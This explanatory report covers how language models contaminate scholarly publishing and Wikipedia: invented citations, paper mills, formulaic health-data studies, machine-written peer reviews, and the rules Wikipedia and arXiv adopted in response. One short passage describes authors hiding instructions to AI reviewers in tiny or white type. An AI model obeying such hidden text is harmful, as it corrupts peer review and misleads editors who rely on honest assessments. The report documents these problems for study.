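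Invented references can also credit real researchers. The names in them are less likely than those in real references to belong to actual researchers. But the researchers they do name have on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references, and are slightly more likely to have male names.

### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references in arXiv submissions pass moderation. They also examined 30,981 submissions that moderators had rejected, and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of the references in them were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of the submissions containing invented references because of other faults.

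Journals do little better. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Editing and peer review therefore rarely removed such references from the papers that journals published. The comparison includes only accepted papers, so it doesn't show how many papers with invented references journals rejected. Within PubMed Central, the journals with the greatest scientific impact had markedly lower rates of invented references and those with the least had higher rates, but there was no clear trend among the journals in between.

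Reviewers miss invented references partly because a paper may have 30 to 50 references, and looking them all up takes hours of unpaid work. In a small survey by Xu and colleagues, with 94 valid responses, 76.7% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries into their papers unchecked.

### Why the count in The Lancet is far lower

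*Fabricated citations*, published in The Lancet in May 2026 by Topaz and four co-authors from the 26-model study, audited nearly 2.5 million PubMed Central papers. It found at least one invented reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Columbia Nursing, Topaz's institution, reported a total of 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers in its announcement, *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

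Zhao and colleagues estimate twice that many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. At about 51 references per paper, their rate of 0.27% is nearly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives the Lancet audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 as 51.3 per 10,000, so the two studies' rates for the same archive differ by a factor of more than 20.

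The main reason is probably that the Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that PubMed assigns to each paper it lists. This excluded 23% of references, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). An invented work has no such number of its own. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that publishers or PubMed Central usually add the numbers automatically, so an invented reference has one only if the software has matched it to the wrong paper. Topaz's later study of 26 models supports this, since it describes the references flagged in the audit as having the identifiers of unrelated papers.

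The audit would then have counted mainly the invented references that software had mislabelled. If nearly all the other invented references are among the excluded 23%, about 1.2% of the excluded references would have to be invented to reach Zhao's rate, which is plausible. The auditors also tested how often their flags were right, but not how many invented references they had missed, so their count is a minimum. Zhao's figure is the better guide to the total, although it depends on the baseline.

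Both studies show the sharpest rise from mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. The Lancet audit's rate was about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and 57 in early 2026, more than a twelvefold increase. Over nearly the same period, the estimated share of biomedical papers written with a model's help rose less than fivefold, from 19% to 89%. Authors relying on models for more of their references, rather than just more authors using them to polish prose, would explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause is AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically. However, Tay found that dedicated academic search tools almost never invent references, so this explanation fits poorly unless general chatbots with web search lack the same checks. The Lancet audit could not determine causes, but it also mentions paper mills, businesses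 that sell fake or formulaic papers.

### Counts that people checked by hand

Smaller studies in which people looked up each suspicious reference give more certainty about individual cases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covers all 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. A program flagged citations whose titles it couldn't find, and the researchers then checked the 2,950 papers with at least one flag. They confirmed an invented reference in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 (0.28% of that year's papers) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At the most recent conference, the share was 3.7%. The program checked only citations that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences, so the true numbers are higher.

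In *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference, Denny, Barbre and colleagues searched 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021. They confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the number of invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one.

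Only 13 of those 30 references were invented outright. The other 17 were hybrids that combined a real title with false details, always including some false author names. One credited a well-known paper on AI code generation to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Whether a hybrid refers to a work that doesn't exist is partly a matter of definition, but a reader who looks for a paper with that title by those authors will not find one. Zhao and colleagues regard such cases as a minor source of error. If hybrids were as common in other fields as in computing education, the true total would be more than twice their estimate, though 30 references are too few to show that.

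Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues. Their program flagged 2,530 references, which 16 people reviewed over about a month, confirming 739 invalid references in 604 papers. In 2025, 1.61% of papers had at least one invalid reference, up from an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024. Part of that earlier period came after ChatGPT's release, but invalid references are not new. Authors have long copied citations from other papers without opening the originals, which spreads errors.

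Estimates for similar venues can differ widely. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a study in which Russinovich and co-authors examined papers from two 2025 conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. About one in twenty contained at least two references that were probably invented. This is three times the rate that Xu and colleagues found for 2025, even though Xu's team counted papers with even one invalid reference. However, Xu's team confirmed each case by hand, while Russinovich's figure is for likely cases.

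### Real references that look invented

Automated citation checks can be badly wrong. In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter, who studies information systems, reported that an automated check could not trace 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the figure in November and explained how the check had produced it.

İlter's first program read the references from PDF files. When the conversion to text lost a space, the program joined a valid identifier to the text after it, looked up the resulting string and found nothing. It also treated pieces of tables as references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it classified as untraceable was an invented reference.

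For the second audit, İlter used the papers' typesetting source files and examined 326 doubtful references more closely. He found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. Nine were in papers from which the first program had extracted nothing. Eleven of the 13 came from two papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found invented references spread thinly across papers. Because the sample is small and the invented references are so clustered, the true rate is less certain than İlter's margin of 0.08% to 0.25% implies.

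Zhao and colleagues also took some of their references from PDFs, but conversion errors are unlikely to explain the rise they found. These errors were already happening in 2022, so subtracting the baseline removes them. An audit of recent papers alone has no baseline to subtract, so the auditors have to look up the references that the program flags.

Real works can also be missing from the catalogues. İlter found 19 among the 326 doubtful references. Theses, workshop papers and articles in languages other than English are especially likely to be missing, so authors who cite them face a greater risk of false accusation. Sometimes the catalogue is wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. The most common cause, in 229 cases, was that the publisher's data differed from the printed paper. One record, for example, had "Ches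 nevar" instead of "Chesñevar".

### What reference-checking tools can and cannot do

Several free tools now look up a paper's references automatically. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, ranging from wrong publication details to works that nobody could find.

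| Tool | Problem references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The best tools caught almost every faulty reference but also flagged about half of the sound ones. At that rate, RefChecker would flag about 20 of the 40 references in a faultless paper. The test covered only three documents, and the tools may do better on the kind of papers they were built for. Sakai's team, which built HalluCiteChecker, did a similar screening of computational linguistics papers using good catalogues for that field, and flagged only 0.55% of all citations.

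The number of flagged citations in a paper helps distinguish invented references from software errors. Only 5% of papers with one citation flagged by Sakai and colleagues' program contained a confirmed invention, compared with 41% of those with three flags, 61% of those with four, and all ten papers with nine or more. An editor who is short of time could start with the papers that have several flags, but stopping there would miss most of the affected papers, two-thirds of which had only one or two flags.

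Hybrid references, which mix real and invented details, are hard to detect with a tool that checks only one detail. İlter found a reference to a well-known paper, Self-Refine, that gave the correct arXiv number but an invented list of authors and an altered title. A tool that looks up only the number would accept it, and one that compares only titles would accept a real title with false authors. It makes sense to compare authors as well, but doing so identified only two of the nine hybrids in İlter's sample, partly because searches for some of the altered titles did not find the real work.

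A search for a cited work cannot establish that the work supports the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on biomedical questions, nearly all the works the agents cited existed. But two language models that judged the citations from titles and abstracts rated 16% and 11% of them, respectively, as pointing to the wrong paper.

These tools are useful for making a list of references to look up, particularly if authors run them before submitting. An editor who rejected papers based on the tools' results alone would reject many sound ones.

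### What an invented reference shows about a paper

An invented reference proves that none of the authors read the cited work. It does not prove that a model wrote the paper, or even that the authors got the reference from a model. Sakai and colleagues found an invented paper listed in Google Scholar, where anyone could have copied the citation. The results may still be right, since someone can run a careful experiment and then ask a chatbot for a few references to fill out the introduction.

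An invented reference is a good reason to doubt the others in the same paper. In the test of 26 models, those from 2026 invented about a third of the references they were asked for. An author who took references from such a model without checking them would cite one or two real works they had not read for every invented one. Zhao and colleagues found indirect evidence of this. In papers with unmatched references, the real references were skewed towards prominent researchers, as the invented ones were, which suggests that a model had chosen some of them too.

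Researchers disagree about whether journals should retract papers with invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, argue for retraction in every case, because authors are responsible for everything in a paper. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on the reference's role in supporting the results. Topaz similarly thinks a correction is more proportionate when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. In the Lancet audit, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, though many probably did not know about the problem before the audit. ArXiv now threatens authors with a one-year ban for invented references and other clear signs of unchecked AI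 output.

Resnik's test seems right for judging whether a paper's conclusions can stand. If a clinical trial report cites an invented reference for the claim that a disease is common, removing the reference would leave the trial's results unchanged. In a review article, the cited works are the evidence, so removing one may remove the support for a conclusion. Reviews in the Lancet audit had a 57% higher rate of invented references than other papers, perhaps partly because they cite more works. In one paper in the audit, on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were to works that do not exist.

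## Machine-made papers in journals and on preprint servers

An otherwise sound paper can contain an invented reference. In other papers, software supplied much of the substance. Some of these still contain a chatbot's remarks. Paper mills write others for sale, and some authors repeatedly run one simple analysis on public health data. A few papers are competent work that an AI system did mostly by itself.

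### Leftover chatbot phrases

In 2024 the journal Radiology Case Reports published an article about an infant with injured blood vessels in the liver. One sentence in it turned into a chatbot's apology for having no patient data, "as I am an AI language model". The journal later removed the article, which is one of 92 entries in Retraction Watch's *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing*. The list relies on a search method by Guillaume Cabanac, who also searched for SCIgen papers. It includes one article twice, and two studies seem to appear both as preprints and in published form. It also includes two peer reviews and an author's reply to reviewers.

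Early in 2024, 404 Media searched Google Scholar for "As of my last knowledge update", a stock phrase of older chatbots. It found 115 articles that seemed to contain pasted chatbot text, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated nonsense is leaking into scientific journals*.

A leftover chatbot phrase is mainly useful as a clue to other problems. The reference list of a PLOS ONE article on teaching methods contained "regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT. This prompted a check of the whole list, and 18 of the 76 references appeared not to exist. The editors retracted the article. If the authors had left the phrase out, the references might never have been checked. Light proofreading removes such phrases, so a fall in their number would not mean that authors had started checking what they paste.

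In the best-known failure of this sort, Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology published an article in February 2024 with an AI-generated diagram of a rat with anatomically impossible genitals, and retracted it three days later. The article credited the image generator Midjourney, but disclosure does not prevent such errors if nobody checks the images. Altered images can be harder to spot. In 2026 the New England Journal of Medicine retracted a case study because of AI-manipulated imagery, Retraction Watch reported.

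In a 2024 study quoted on Slashdot, researchers examined a selection of apparently GPT-written papers in Google Scholar, which lists them alongside peer-reviewed work. Many were about health, the environment or computing, and the researchers warned that people could use such papers to manipulate the evidence on controversial questions. The worry is reasonable, but a selection doesn't show how common these papers are or that anyone planted them for this purpose.

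Publishers often leave papers in place despite evidence of undeclared AI use. Alex Glynn, who collects suspected cases, thinks publishers could retract papers with clear misuse more promptly, according to Bradford's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*.

### Paper mills

Paper mills sell authorship to researchers who need publications for a job or a promotion. In October 2026, the journal Bioengineered retracted 119 papers during an investigation of suspected paper-mill activity and other problems, according to Retraction Watch's *Bioengineered retracts 119 more papers as investigation continues* (2026). Clarivate had dropped the journal from Web of Science, its index of reputable journals, in May 2025, and the publisher, Taylor & Francis, stopped accepting new submissions two months later.

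Paper mills that resell existing work can use software that swaps in synonyms to get it past plagiarism checkers, but this leaves tortured phrases behind. Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026) reports that IOP Publishing has retracted nearly 100 conference papers containing such phrases. One paper discussed "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", presumably meaning smart grids and smart homes.

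A language model can reword a paper without leaving such traces. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, tested this on three medical topics that already had five or six near-identical papers each. They spent about two hours on each fake, using models from OpenAI and Google to rewrite the existing papers, then changing the group of patients and adjusting the numbers to fit.

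Maupin and colleagues ran the fakes through iThenticate, a program that reports how much of a text matches each source in its database. Between 14% and 26% of each fake matched text in the database, but no single source accounted for more than 5%, the level at which they expected an editor to become suspicious. The fakes also contained no tortured phrases. The team did not send them to a journal, so the test shows only that text matching is easy to defeat. Reviewers might still have noticed that the study was not new.

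Retractions give a rough idea of how much bad work publishers have caught. The Retraction Watch Database listed more than 65,000 retractions by July 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026). Sokolov (2026), in *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026*, found that 23.6% of the retractions from 2025 had a tag for computer-aided or computer-generated content. The publisher Hindawi retracted a huge number of papers in 2023, but none of the tagged retractions from 2025 were Hindawi's, so its clean-up can't explain the figure.

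This is not the share of retractions that chatbots caused, because the tag's wording also fits older software such as SCIgen, and a journal can have several reasons for retracting one paper. Investigations often take years, so many retractions concern papers older than ChatGPT. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, adds that a paper mill can operate undetected in a journal until it causes a mass retraction, which may skew the figures for that year.

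### Formulaic studies of health data

Paper mills can use free government data instead of inventing their own. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data through interviews and examinations of about 10,000 people every two years. Its latest release has over 700 variables, which free software can load into a statistics program. An author can pick one possible cause, such as vitamin D, and one illness, such as depression, test whether the two are correlated, and write up the result.

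Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers of this kind. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

Many of the findings may be due to chance. With 700 variables, there are about 245,000 pairs to test. Even if no two variables were related, more than 12,000 pairs would pass the usual test of statistical significance, p < 0.05. A researcher who tests many pairs is supposed to apply a stricter standard, but authors who each report a single test see no need to.

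Suchak and colleagues therefore took 28 papers on depression and treated them as one large study, using the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction:

p_adjusted = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k

Here m is the number of tests and k is a result's rank when the results are ordered from smallest to largest p-value. The link between depression and muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008, which ranked 15th. The corrected value is 0.008 × 28 × 3.93 / 15, or 0.059, so the result is no longer significant. The same happened to 15 of the 28 results.

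This doesn't prove that those 15 links are false, because the correction is strict. But the correction counts only published tests, so even correcting for 28 tests is too lenient if the authors also tried other pairs and left out the failures.

Choosing which years to analyse gives authors more chances of a significant result. Of 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available years. Two of these linked the measure to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had diabetes data from 1999 to 2020.

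Authors also publish the same finding repeatedly. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same illness in the same population as another paper. The number rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked kidney disease to a score for diet and lifestyle. Some repeats appeared in the same journal.

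Six papers about the same survey can be mistaken for six independent confirmations. One careful analysis found that the link between vitamin D and depression disappears after accounting for diet quality and access to food. Three simpler papers report the link as real and have 30 citations between them, while the careful one has two. Anyone who judges the evidence by counting papers or citations will get this question wrong.

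Some of the repetition may be innocent. Maupin and colleagues point out that a chatbot can give a newcomer enough knowledge to run an analysis, but not enough to know that other groups have already done it.

Health datasets other than NHANES are also targets. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would mention each of a range of health datasets. For nine datasets, the number of papers clearly exceeded the forecast. Together, these nine appeared in 23,005 papers in 2025, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than forecast. The number of genomics papers, used as a comparison, grew only 1.4-fold.

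Titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US government health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%. Across the nine datasets, the number of papers grew 4.2-fold in China and 1.9-fold elsewhere. Much of the US growth came from papers using TriNetX, a database that only licensed institutions can use, so neither Chinese authors nor free access can explain all of the overall growth.

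Spick and colleagues counted these papers but did not assess each one, so some of the extra 11,577 are surely good. In *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, Ide and Nakayama (2026) ask whether even the formulaic studies are entirely without meaning, since NHANES has long been valuable for exploratory research. A quick test can suggest a question worth studying, but it is much less useful if the author doesn't say how many other tests came first.

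Computer science has a version of this problem with review articles, which need no new data. In October 2025 arXiv announced that its computer science section was receiving hundreds of them a month, and that most were little more than annotated bibliographies. It attributed part of the volume to language models. This is a clear case of contamination by volume, since every sentence in such an article may be true.

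### More papers from each author

The broadest evidence on output comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified LLM-assisted abstracts by their vocabulary, using older abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5 as the sample of machine writing.

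They counted authors as adopters from the first preprint whose abstract showed clear signs of a model. They then compared the change in each adopter's monthly output with the change over the same period among similar authors who had not adopted one. To keep the boom in AI research from distorting the results, they left out papers from the core AI fields. Adopters' output rose by these amounts relative to the other authors:

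| Archive | All adopters | Asian names, institutions in Asia | Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 37.7% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | 40.0% |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

Names and institutions are a rough guide to someone's first language, but the pattern is consistent with models saving the most time for people who write in a second language.

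The study can't prove that the models caused the increase. Researchers may start using a chatbot just when they have several results to write up. Prolific authors also give the detection method more chances to flag an abstract. Adopters who edit a model's text heavily may be counted in the comparison group, which would make the effect look too small. The increase held up under different detection methods and thresholds, so some association is fairly certain, though its size is uncertain. The data also predate reasoning models and AI research agents, which can do much more than tidy a draft.

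### Why good prose tells editors less

Kusumegi and colleagues also examined whether a paper's style still gives a clue to its quality. They measured style with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which is lower for harder text:

Flesch score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, while one with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21. As a rough measure of quality, the researchers checked whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

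Preprints without signs of language-model use were more likely to be published if their writing was more complex. The relationship was reversed for assisted preprints, so the most complex of them were the least likely to be published. Assisted preprints were also more complex on average. The same pattern held for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with quality measured by reviewers' scores.

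Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written language often disguises weak research. A likely reason is that authors with solid results ask a model for light corrections, while those with little to report let it write whole passages. But reviewers may also have recognised a chatbot's style and marked papers down for it, in which case the reversal is partly due to their dislike of the prose. The Flesch score measures the length of words and sentences, not clarity, so the study is weaker evidence about plain, well-organised writing.

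The loss of good writing as a sign of sound work matters most when an editor decides in a few minutes whether to send a paper to reviewers. In an invented example, a journal receives 40 sound papers and 60 weak ones, and 80% of the sound papers and 30% of the weak ones are well written. An editor who keeps only the well-written papers has 50 left, and 64% of them are sound. If a language model polishes every paper, all 100 pass and only 40% are sound. If the number of weak papers then doubles, 160 pass and 25% are sound, so reviewers have more than three times as many papers to read as they did originally.

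Reviewers gave lower scores to the more complex of the assisted ICLR papers, so people who read closely can apparently still recognise weak work. Editors short of time may instead judge papers by the author's reputation or university. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that this would undo some of the gains that researchers outside the leading institutions have made with the models.

### Reviewers' time and machine-written reviews

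Byrne and Stender (2025) write in *More science friction for less science fiction* that formulaic NHANES manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed the processes at some journals. In *AI Content is Tainting Preprints*, Price (2025) quotes a Nature report that describes the psychology archive PsyArXiv as one of many preprint servers dealing with suspicious submissions, some of them apparently from paper mills.

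Nobody seems to have measured how much extra work these papers have created, but the reviewing time can be roughly estimated. If two reviewers each spent five hours on every one of the 11,577 extra health papers, they spent about 116,000 hours in total, or a year's work for nearly 70 people. This leaves out rejected manuscripts and any earlier reviews of the accepted papers at other journals.

Some reviewers also use models to save time. Digital Scholarship's *Is ChatGPT corrupting peer review?* (2024) quotes Nature on a study that searched peer reviews for adjectives typical of chatbots. The results suggested that chatbots had substantially modified up to 17% of the reviews, but did not show whether reviewers had used them to write the whole text or only to improve a draft. The reviews came from AI conferences, including ICLR 2024, so models probably helped write some of the assessments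 that Kusumegi and colleagues used to measure quality.

The practice has since grown. In November 2025 Pangram announced that its detector had classified about 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Reviewers at an AI conference are probably more willing than most to use chatbots, so the share in other fields may be lower.

Some authors try to take advantage of reviewers' use of chatbots. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* covers published papers that contain instructions to an AI reviewer. Authors can hide such an instruction in tiny or white type, which a person won't see but a chatbot will process. The trick works only if a reviewer gives the manuscript to a chatbot, so authors who tried it evidently expected some reviewers to do so.

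Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that specialised AI programs could help reviewers by pointing out inconsistent methods or checking claims, which would leave them more time for judgement. But if an author submits unchecked text and a reviewer returns unchecked comments, the paper would count as peer-reviewed although no person had read it closely.

### What researchers and science gain

A model may save researchers who work in a second language days of writing on each paper. So some of the additional papers probably report good research that would otherwise have come out later or not at all.

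Models may also lead researchers to a wider range of earlier work. Kusumegi and colleagues had records of 246 million visits to arXiv papers, including which search engine each reader came from. After Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to Bing in February 2023, Bing's users opened books 26.3% more often than expected from the trend among Google's users. They also opened newer and less-cited papers.

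Reference lists changed in the same direction. After adopting a language model, authors cited 11.9% more books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and no more famous than before. This is evidence against the fear that chatbot use leads everyone to cite the same few classics. It doesn't show that authors read what they cited, and some citations of obscure works may be unsupported.

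Language models have also contributed to valid discoveries. Kusumegi and colleagues cite two published in Nature. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, has a language model propose short programs, runs and scores them automatically, and gives the best back to the model to improve. It found new solutions to a problem about arranging points so that no three lie on a line. The Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents working with human researchers, designed small antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19, and laboratory tests showed that some bound to newer variants. In both cases, a program or an experiment checked the output, so the results did not depend on trusting the model.

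In those projects, people wrote the papers and took responsibility for them. The company Sakana AI went further in 2025, when its AI Scientist system produced three papers from the initial idea to the final text. The company submitted them to an ICLR workshop with the organisers' agreement. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it before publication as planned. The workshop had lower standards than the main conference, and three papers are a tiny sample. But the result shows that reviewers could already find such a paper acceptable in 2025, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

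Competent AI-made papers are contamination only in the sense that AI produced them, unless they arrive faster than anyone can check them. They are also the hardest to count, because they contain no leftover chatbot phrases or obvious errors.

### Pressure to publish

Many of these harms are older than language models. Universities and hospitals that reward staff for publishing more papers created demand for paper mills, and journals that charge authors for each accepted paper earn more by accepting more. SCIgen papers and tortured phrases got past reviewers before ChatGPT existed. Popular Science noted that journals had retracted more than 10,000 papers in a single year, mostly for reasons with no known link to AI.

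Chatbots can't have started the surge in NHANES papers, though they may well have sped it up. The count rose from about four a year to 33 in 2022, and ChatGPT didn't come out until 30 November of that year. Suchak and colleagues inferred the use of AI from the timing and the repetitive format, and did not test for machine-written text. Someone with a template and a statistics package could have produced many of the papers without a chatbot.

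Other harms do come from language models. Before them, a paper mill could not reword a paper in fluent English in two hours, and a reviewer could not produce a plausible report on a paper without reading it. The number of papers has grown both because authors already wanted to publish more and because the models made each paper easier to write.

Genomics offers a precedent for dealing with the older part of the problem. Spick and colleagues recall that the field once produced many findings that nobody could reproduce. Researchers responded with much stricter significance thresholds, combined analyses of many studies, and public registration of study plans in advance. These measures work against false findings whether a person or a model wrote them up. Researchers also encouraged open data, but Spick and colleagues doubt that this will work now that anyone can mine a public dataset with AI.

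## Which rules Wikipedia, preprint servers and journals have adopted

The English and German editions of Wikipedia now forbid most text written by a language model, even when it is accurate. Preprint servers and journals usually accept such text if a named person takes responsibility for it. arXiv has also limited how many papers one person can submit, whether or not a language model wrote them.

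### Banning the text or holding the author responsible

The argument for banning machine-written text starts with its error rate. When Wiki Education's staff checked Wikipedia articles that a detector had flagged as machine-written, more than two-thirds failed verification. Checking text takes much longer than pasting it in, and volunteers usually have to do it because many contributors post the text unchecked, since it already looks finished. If all this is true, refusing every machine-written article would save an encyclopedia's volunteers a great deal of work, at the loss of a few good articles.

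One can accept this argument without believing that machine-written text is bad in itself, though some editors do value human writing for its own sake. The influential editor Barkeep49 hopes that readers will come to see the advantages of an encyclopedia written by people, as Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

The main objection to the ban is that editors often can't tell which text is AI-generated. A contributor who admits to using a chatbot breaks the rule even after checking its paragraph against every source, while one who checks nothing and denies using it may not be caught. The ban therefore gives people a reason to hide their use of chatbots, which makes it harder for editors to know what most needs checking. The argument for the ban also weakens if models learn to cite sources accurately.

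The alternative is to let authors use any tool but hold them responsible for whatever they submit, with a penalty for submitting output they haven't checked. Readers need true claims with sources that support them, and a correct sentence is equally useful whoever wrote it. Authors are in the best position to check a model's output, since they chose to use the model and saw the text first.

This works only if someone finds the mistake and can show that the author was careless. A leftover chatbot remark shows carelessness, but an author can easily delete it. A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim looks much like an honest misreading.

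Holding authors responsible also works only if they have something to lose. Scientists publish under their own names, and a year's suspension from arXiv could damage a career. Most Wikipedia editors use pseudonyms, the articles have no byline, and a blocked editor can open another account, though that is against the rules. This is probably part of why Wikipedia's editors and arXiv's managers adopted different rules.

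These are the main rules they have adopted since mid-2025:

| Date | Institution | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | English Wikipedia | Administrators may delete unreviewed AI-generated pages without a discussion |
| October 2025 | arXiv | Review articles and position papers in computer science need peer review first |
| November 2025 | English Wikipedia | Editors should not use a model to write new articles from scratch |
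| January 2026 | arXiv | First-time authors need an endorsement from an established author |
| February 2026 | German Wikipedia | Editors may not add articles that a model generated |
| March 2026 | English Wikipedia | Editors may not use a model to generate or rewrite article text |
| May 2026 | arXiv | Authors who submit unchecked model output face a one-year ban |
| August 2026 | English Wikipedia | Quick deletion covers unambiguously AI-generated pages |
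| October 2026 | arXiv | Each person may submit two papers a month |

### How English Wikipedia arrived at a ban

In 2023, English Wikipedia's editors thought a ban too harsh because AI tools could save them work. Their first firm measure, in August 2025, let administrators delete pages without discussion, but only if the pages contained plain signs of unreviewed AI output, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user. Deleting an article normally takes a seven-day discussion, as heise online explains in *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that editors need to be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can produce them.

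At that point Wikipedia still penalized only careless use of a model. Lebleu, the co-founder of WikiProject AI Cleanup, called the rule a "band-aid" because AI-generated articles without such obvious signs stayed up for a week while editors discussed them.

Wikipedia's first general guideline on writing articles with large language models took effect on 24 November 2025, according to Willison (2025). In that version, the rule was two sentences long. It said that the models were useful but not good at creating entire articles, and that editors should not use them to write new articles from scratch. Editors could still paste a chatbot's paragraphs into an existing article without breaking the rule. Adair reports that many editors regarded the guideline as a placeholder.

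A proposal to expand the guideline failed, although the discussion showed support for a similar change. Lebleu then drafted another version with help from AI Cleanup. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, Lebleu recalls that administrators were receiving more and more reports about language models, and that "holdouts of cautious optimism" among the editors were becoming worried. In early March 2026, editors also had to deal with the agent TomWikiAssist. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can work around the clock and cause disruption on a much larger scale than a person, even one using a language model.

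Editors accepted the new version on 20 March 2026. 404 Media reports the vote as 40 to 2, a figure Quartz repeats, while others report 44 to 2. Adair describes a discussion among more than 40 editors, which fits either count. The difference hardly matters, because Wikipedia's editors are supposed to settle such questions by weighing arguments, not by counting votes. Both counts show overwhelming support among the participants, who were a tiny and self-selected share of the site's editors.

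German Wikipedia had banned machine-written articles a month earlier, with a majority of almost two-thirds. Its editors may still use AI for research, machine translation and finding errors, according to heise online. The two votes put different questions to different groups, so the narrower German margin doesn't show that German editors were less worried.

In August 2026 English Wikipedia's editors extended the quick-deletion rule from "LLM-generated pages without human review" to "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". Within a year the test had changed from whether anyone had reviewed a page to whether a model had written it. Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026), in *Again and Again*, report that the change added more technical signs for administrators to look for and left some doubt about computer code.

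### What editors may still do

The March 2026 version of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allows editors to ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, but they must review the suggestions and the model must not add any content. Editors may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition.

It is less clear how much refinement this exception permits. Wikipedia's information page on large language models, which explains the rules but has no formal authority, interprets it narrowly. The page lists corrections to spelling, punctuation and formatting, and minor changes such as splitting an overlong sentence, but treats real rephrasing as rewriting, which is forbidden. An editor who accepts a chatbot's new wording for three clumsy sentences might therefore comply with the guideline as written but break the rule as the page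 explains it.

Wikipedia's guidance on LLM-assisted translation allows editors to put a model's raw translation in a personal workspace or a draft, but they must immediately label it as needing review by someone skilled in both languages. heise online adds that translators must also check the original article's sources.

The ban covers what goes into an article. An editor may still ask a chatbot to find repeated information in a long article, propose an outline or criticise a draft, but must then decide which suggestions are sound and write the text. Other editors may strike out or hide discussion comments that a model obviously generated, and people who repeatedly post such comments can be blocked.

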